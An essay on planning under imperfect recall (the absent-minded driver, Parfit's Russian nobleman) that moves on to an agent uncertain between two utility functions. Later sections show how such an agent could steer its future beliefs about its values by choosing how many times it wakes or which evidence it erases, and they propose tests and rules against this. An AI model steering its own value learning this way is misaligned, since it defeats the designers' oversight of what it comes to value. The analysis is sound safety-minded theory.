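Giang could decide today how much time he will spend with Gail and what would make him stop, so that the decision isn't left to his later self. More generally, someone who shouldn't defer to a later self can choose a plan now that covers each situation that may arise, and then follow it. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call this the *ex ante* perspective. Taking this perspective means considering what an agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time, which may be hypothetical.

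Schelling's lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, published in 1983, discusses people who would decide differently if they could make the final choice early and rule out a change of mind. His examples include panic, stage fright and spending binges, which all alter what a person wants. But a plan can conflict with a later choice even if the person's wants never change.

### The absent-minded driver

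In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he must spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

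If he must either always exit or always continue, he should continue and settle for the motel. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose he continues with probability p each time. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and he ends up at the motel if he continues twice, so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

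Now he reaches an exit. His credence that it is the first should be the probability of reaching that exit divided by the number of exits he expects to reach. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls this rule *generalized thirding*, because it gives Sleeping Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads. The driver is sure to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so his credence is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he chooses p afresh, for this exit and any later one, he expects

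3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

The second bracket is his expected payoff if he is already at the second exit. The total is greatest when p is 1/3. He calculates that switching from 2/3 to 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who switches at every exit is following the plan p = 1/3, which has an expected payoff of only 1.

Arntzenius's customer at the juice stand also reversed her choice predictably, but her preferences changed, whereas the driver's utilities are fixed. He has learned nothing at the exit either, since he knew in the bar that he would reach one, and the only change is that he no longer knows where he is.

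Switching also gives him a reason to switch again. If he now continues only a third of the time, he is less likely to have passed the first exit, so his credence that he is there rises to 3/4 and he prefers p = 1/2. Further revisions converge on p = 4/9, where he has no reason to revise again. Piccione and Rubinstein call such a strategy *time consistent*. It is the only one in this problem, and it is worth about 1.19, less than his original plan.

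The repaired form of reflection does better. Under it, the present self should defer to what the later self would think if told the time, or in this case the place. A driver who learns that he is at the first exit recalculates and gets 2/3 again. At the second exit he would certainly want to leave, but he gets there only if he has already continued once, so he wouldn't hold that opinion in every outcome.

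### Whether the driver controls more than one exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. On their account, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, because he isn't at the other one. He also knows that whatever reasoning is right at one exit is right at both. So he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed by the plan and ask only whether to depart from it here:

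- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. His mistake was to evaluate a single choice as if it would determine what he does at both exits.

Piccione and Rubinstein also considered this answer, and they proved that every plan that is best in advance passes the same check. The proof depends on counting visits to each exit, which is why causal thirders agree with good advance planners. If the driver instead followed Lewis's approach to Sleeping Beauty, he would divide the probability of each complete journey among the exits on it. His credence that he is at the first exit would then be 2/3. Continuing would look worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, so he would drive to the motel every time.

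In a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that he is changing his action only this once. He will face identical circumstances again, so surely his choice is evidence about what he will do then. This challenge from evidential decision theory can be met on its own terms, since a driver who counts his choice as evidence about both exits can reach the same plan by using Lewis's credences. Like an evidential thirder in Beauty's position, he goes wrong if he counts the second exit twice.

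They also describe a case in which the present act does control both exits. The driver consults a program that works out his strategy. He can type Y to follow it, or N to replace it with a program that will continue with some fixed probability at this exit and any later one. Suppose the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. If he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, typing N looks worth 1.8 and typing Y only 1.6. Piccione and Rubinstein found it intuitive that a rational driver should always type Y.

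The intuition is mistaken because N gives him an option he didn't have in the bar. If he randomizes whether to type N, he will sometimes follow the original program at the first exit and the replacement at the second, where leaving is better. Typing N a quarter of the time has an expected payoff of 1.375, which is more than 4/3. A driver who knew about the keyboard should therefore have included it in his plan. The case shows that the best plan depends on what the agent will be able to do later, including any power to bind himself.

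### Limits of checking one act at a time

A plan can pass the one-act check and still be poor. Suppose you will hide a spare key under the left or right flowerpot, then forget which, and have time to look under only one. Finding it on the right is worth 2 because that pot is nearer the door, finding it on the left is worth 1, and not finding it is worth 0. "Hide it on the left and look on the left" passes the check, since changing either act alone would leave you locked out. You have to compare whole plans to see that hiding it on the right and looking there is better. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with the same structure.

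Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that finding the best whole plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on all but tiny examples. They therefore looked for plans that an agent can't improve by deviating "just this one time". Across 61 test problems, a family of methods called regret matching, which had worked well on games such as poker, found such plans faster than standard techniques, often by orders of magnitude. But a plan of this kind may not be the best one, as the flowerpots example shows.

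Cases of forgetting matter partly because developers may want AI agents to forget. A safety test in a simulated environment is more informative if the agent can't tell whether it has been in a simulation before. A medical system that screens blood donors may have to delete what it learned about the people it turned away.

One advantage of planning in advance is that it doesn't require a theory of self-locating belief. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies a negotiator who can't tell how far the bargaining has gone. In its model, the equilibria are the same whether she commits to a strategy beforehand or decides on the spot, but only deciding on the spot requires assumptions about how far she believes the bargaining has gone.

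Cooper and colleagues try to extend the agreement between planning and causal reasoning to Newcomb's problem, in a version with $1,000 in one box and possibly $1,000,000 in the other. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, she may be the simulation. With credence 1/2 that she is, a causal decision theorist should take only the uncertain box, which is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both. They show that suitable self-locating beliefs make the best advance policy permissible under causal decision theory in a wide range of problems. The method fails in some problems where a small change in the agent's policy changes the prediction abruptly. It also requires her to believe that she may be part of a prediction even when nobody is running a simulation. Someone who finds that incredible can adopt the policy in advance instead.

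### The Russian nobleman

The driver's earlier and later selves both want him to get home, so neither loses if he sticks to the plan. Binding a later self is harder to justify when that self will want something else.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he begs. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

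Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Clouded judgment is an exception, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he told you to withhold, or when Ulysses hears the Sirens. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit holds that a person's identity over time consists largely in connections of memory, intention and character, which vary in strength. If they become weak enough, we can speak of a later self replacing an earlier one. The wife may then reasonably believe that she made her promise to a young man who is gone and can't release her, just as a dead friend can't release you from a promise to look after his children. Parfit thinks that his view of identity makes this belief more plausible but doesn't prove it.

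Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit applies his view to only half of the arrangement. Parfit also finds it plausible that a person's promise can bind only his present self. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young one has signed away somebody else's inheritance. Beck adds that the husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects, so he should keep some power to release his wife from her promise. She will also have changed over the twenty years, which by the same reasoning weakens her promise.

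A defender of the young man could say that he binds his successor with a legal document, not a promise of his own. That reply meets the objection as worded but leaves the underlying problem. If the older man is someone else, the younger man needs a justification for disposing of the older man's land, and if they are the same person, he should be able to change his mind. The appeal to separate selves therefore does little to support the arrangement.

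Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that, whatever the metaphysics, people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent who will occupy their body later. On that view, the nobleman is making a decision about his own life, as people do whenever they take on a long project, but his later wish to revise the decision is also his own.

It is more useful to ask why the nobleman will change his mind. Overcoming Bias' *Future Self Paternalism* mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord wanted to commit his future selves to giving at least a tenth of their income to charity. It objects that people usually defend paternalism by pointing to ignorance and irrationality, whereas these future selves should be just as rational and better informed. This objection is good if new information will change the nobleman's mind, but weak if his concern for the peasants will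 just fade as he gets used to being rich.

He may expect some of each. Suppose that, by his present values, the gift is worth 10 if it helps the peasants and −10 if it ruins them, perhaps because the estates carry heavy debts, while keeping the land is worth 0. He is 90% sure that the gift would help, and he will know for certain when he inherits. There is a 60% chance that his ideals will have faded by then, in which case he will want to keep the land whatever he has learned.

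| Arrangement | Expected value by his present values |
|---|---|
| He leaves the decision until he inherits | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 |
| His wife must never consent to revoke the gift | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| She must consent if the gift would ruin the peasants, and only then | 9 |

A complete ban is better than leaving the decision open if the chance that his ideals will fade is above 1/9. The last arrangement is better still, because it lets the later self pass on what he has learned without letting him replace the young man's goals with his own. The irrevocable pension scheme offered to Pettigrew's Fernando has no such clause. But these figures are based only on the young man's values. If he thinks Beck has a point, he could give away part of the estate and leave the rest to his later self, who will have to live without the part given away.

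### A sealed envelope

The next case is this reference's own illustration. It combines uncertainty about values with the loss of memory and location.

Someone writes down which of two utility functions, U or W, is correct and seals the note in an envelope. An agent with credence 1/2 in each then goes to sleep. It will wake once if U is correct and n times if W is correct, each time with no memory of any earlier awakenings. Nobody will open the envelope until the experiment is over.

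If the agent counts awakenings as a thirder does, its credence in U on waking will be

(1/2) / (1/2 + n/2) = 1/(1 + n).

With n = 9, this is 0.1. The agent knows this value before it falls asleep, so its expected later credence in U is 0.1, although its present credence is 0.5. The difference violates conservation of expected ethics.

If the agent can set n, it can make itself wake up almost certain of W by choosing a large value. It doesn't have to open the envelope, question anyone selectively or tamper with an answer. Making the learning process uninfluenceable, as Armstrong and colleagues proposed, would not be enough to prevent this, because that property concerns what an agent would conclude from its complete history, which this agent never has.

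A rule that keeps the agent's credence at 1/2 might solve the problem. The next table compares the candidate rules for n = 9. The last column assumes that on each awakening the agent sees a room number drawn at random from 1 to 1,000.

| Rule | Credence in U on waking | After learning that this is the first awakening | On waking and seeing a room number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting awakenings | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
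| Lewis's rule | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Halfer Rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Steadfast halfing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lewis's rule, which Schwarz reaches by averaging accuracy over awakenings, gives 1/2 to the single awakening under U and 1/18 to each of the nine under W. Learning that this is the first awakening rules out eight of those nine, so credence in U rises from 1/2 to 0.9. An agent that sets n and arranges for a clock to be visible can therefore steer itself toward believing U.

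Under the Halfer Rule, an agent that sees room 417 discards the worlds in which it never sees that room. It is about nine times as likely to see room 417 at some point if W is correct, so its credence in U drops to about 0.1. Seeing any other room number would lower its credence in the same way. Conitzer showed the same weakness with a two-coin example. The rule keeps the agent's credence in U at 1/2 only if the awakenings are exactly alike.

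Steadfast halfing gives 1/2 in every column, but only because the agent is certain each time that it is waking for the first time. If W is correct, that belief will be false at eight of the nine awakenings. The rule also gives no credence for an agent who is told that this is the ninth awakening.

Counting awakenings also has the advantage that the agent's credence returns to 1/2, whatever n is, once it learns that this is the first awakening. Conservation of expected ethics then holds in the repaired form, in which the later self knows the time. The remaining danger is that the agent will act before anyone tells it which awakening this is.

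### When the number of awakenings should matter

Whether that is dangerous depends on how the payoffs add up. Let n be 9 again, and suppose the agent can do one task on each awakening. The U-task is worth 3 if U is correct and nothing otherwise, and the W-task is worth 1 if W is correct and nothing otherwise.

| How payoffs accrue | Always do the U-task | Always do the W-task | Best advance plan |
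|---|---|---|---|
| Every awakening counts | 1.5 | 4.5 | Always do the W-task |
| One awakening counts, chosen at random | 1.5 | 0.5 | Always do the U-task |
| Every U-task counts, but one W-task is enough | 1.5 | 0.5 | Do the W-task 13% of the time, worth 1.66 |

If every awakening counts, the agent has nine chances to do some good under W and only one under U. The W-task is therefore the better choice from the start, even though the agent gives W and U equal credence. If only one awakening counts, the extra ones add nothing. In the last row, the agent should randomize as the driver does, because nine attempts will probably include at least one W-task.

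A causal decision theorist who counts awakenings agrees with the best plan in the first two rows. If every awakening counts, the agent compares 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for the U-task with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the W-task. If only one counts, each awakening under W has a 1/9 chance of being the one that counts. The agent then keeps the same credences but lowers its estimate of the stakes under W, so the W-task is worth only 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1.

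Other combinations go wrong. In the envelope case with n = 2, a bet described by Piccione and Rubinstein wins $1.10 on the awakening under U and loses $1 on each awakening under W. A causal decision theorist with a credence of 1/2 in U will accept every time, expecting to gain 5 cents, but the plan of always accepting loses 45 cents on average. An evidential decision theorist who counts awakenings makes the opposite mistake of giving the extra awakenings under W too much weight, as in Beauty's bets.

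An earlier self can steer a later self that neglects how payoffs accrue. Suppose only one awakening counts, but the agent forgets to allow for this when it wakes. It will then value the U-task at 3/(1 + n) and the W-task at n/(1 + n), and do the W-task whenever n is above 3. An earlier self that wanted the W-task done could therefore set n to 4, although this would lower the expected value from 1.5 to 0.5. An agent following the best advance plan would do the U-task whatever n was.

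This suggests testing for steering by limiting the payoffs to one awakening, varying n, and checking whether the agent's choice of task changes. The choice should stay the same. If every awakening counts, the choice should change, and an agent that sets n to 9 for that reason may have done nothing wrong, because the extra chances to satisfy W are worth having by its original, even credences.

### Evidence seen and then erased

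Suppose every awakening counts, n is 9, and before going to sleep the agent scans the envelope with a device that is right 80% of the time. The reading is "U", so the agent's credence in U rises to 0.8. The U-task is now the better plan, since it is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and the W-task is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. But the agent will forget the reading as it falls asleep, so on waking it will do the W-task, as it would have without the reading.

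The agent should keep its present credence and, if it can, leave an instruction to do the U-task. Pierpaolo Battigalli argued that a person can't plan to change what she does later if her later self can't observe the change of plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that a person can pass on a conclusion without the reasons for it. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. Someone may be unable to memorize a detailed report but able to remember what to do about it.

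The instruction also restores some of the lost evidence. If the agent knows that it would have left this instruction only after a reading of "U", its credence in U on waking will be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 9), or about 0.31, instead of 0.1. It will then rate the U-task at 0.92 and the W-task at 0.69, the same ranking as in the plan. Being able to leave an instruction raises the expected value, as calculated before the scan, from 4.5 to 4.8.

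An agent that controls its own memory can also use erasure to steer its later beliefs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) models games in which a player's action can change what the player can later distinguish. Suppose the agent wakes once whichever function is correct, and it erases readings of "U" but keeps readings of "W". If it remembers this policy, it can infer from a missing reading that the device showed "U". Its later credence in U will be 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, which averages to the original 0.5.

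If the agent also forgets the policy, it will treat a missing reading as no evidence and have credence 0.5 in U. Its expected later credence is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35, so it has steered itself toward W without falsifying anything. To prevent this, the agent or its designers should decide which readings to erase before taking any, and keep a copy of that rule where the agent will find it on waking.
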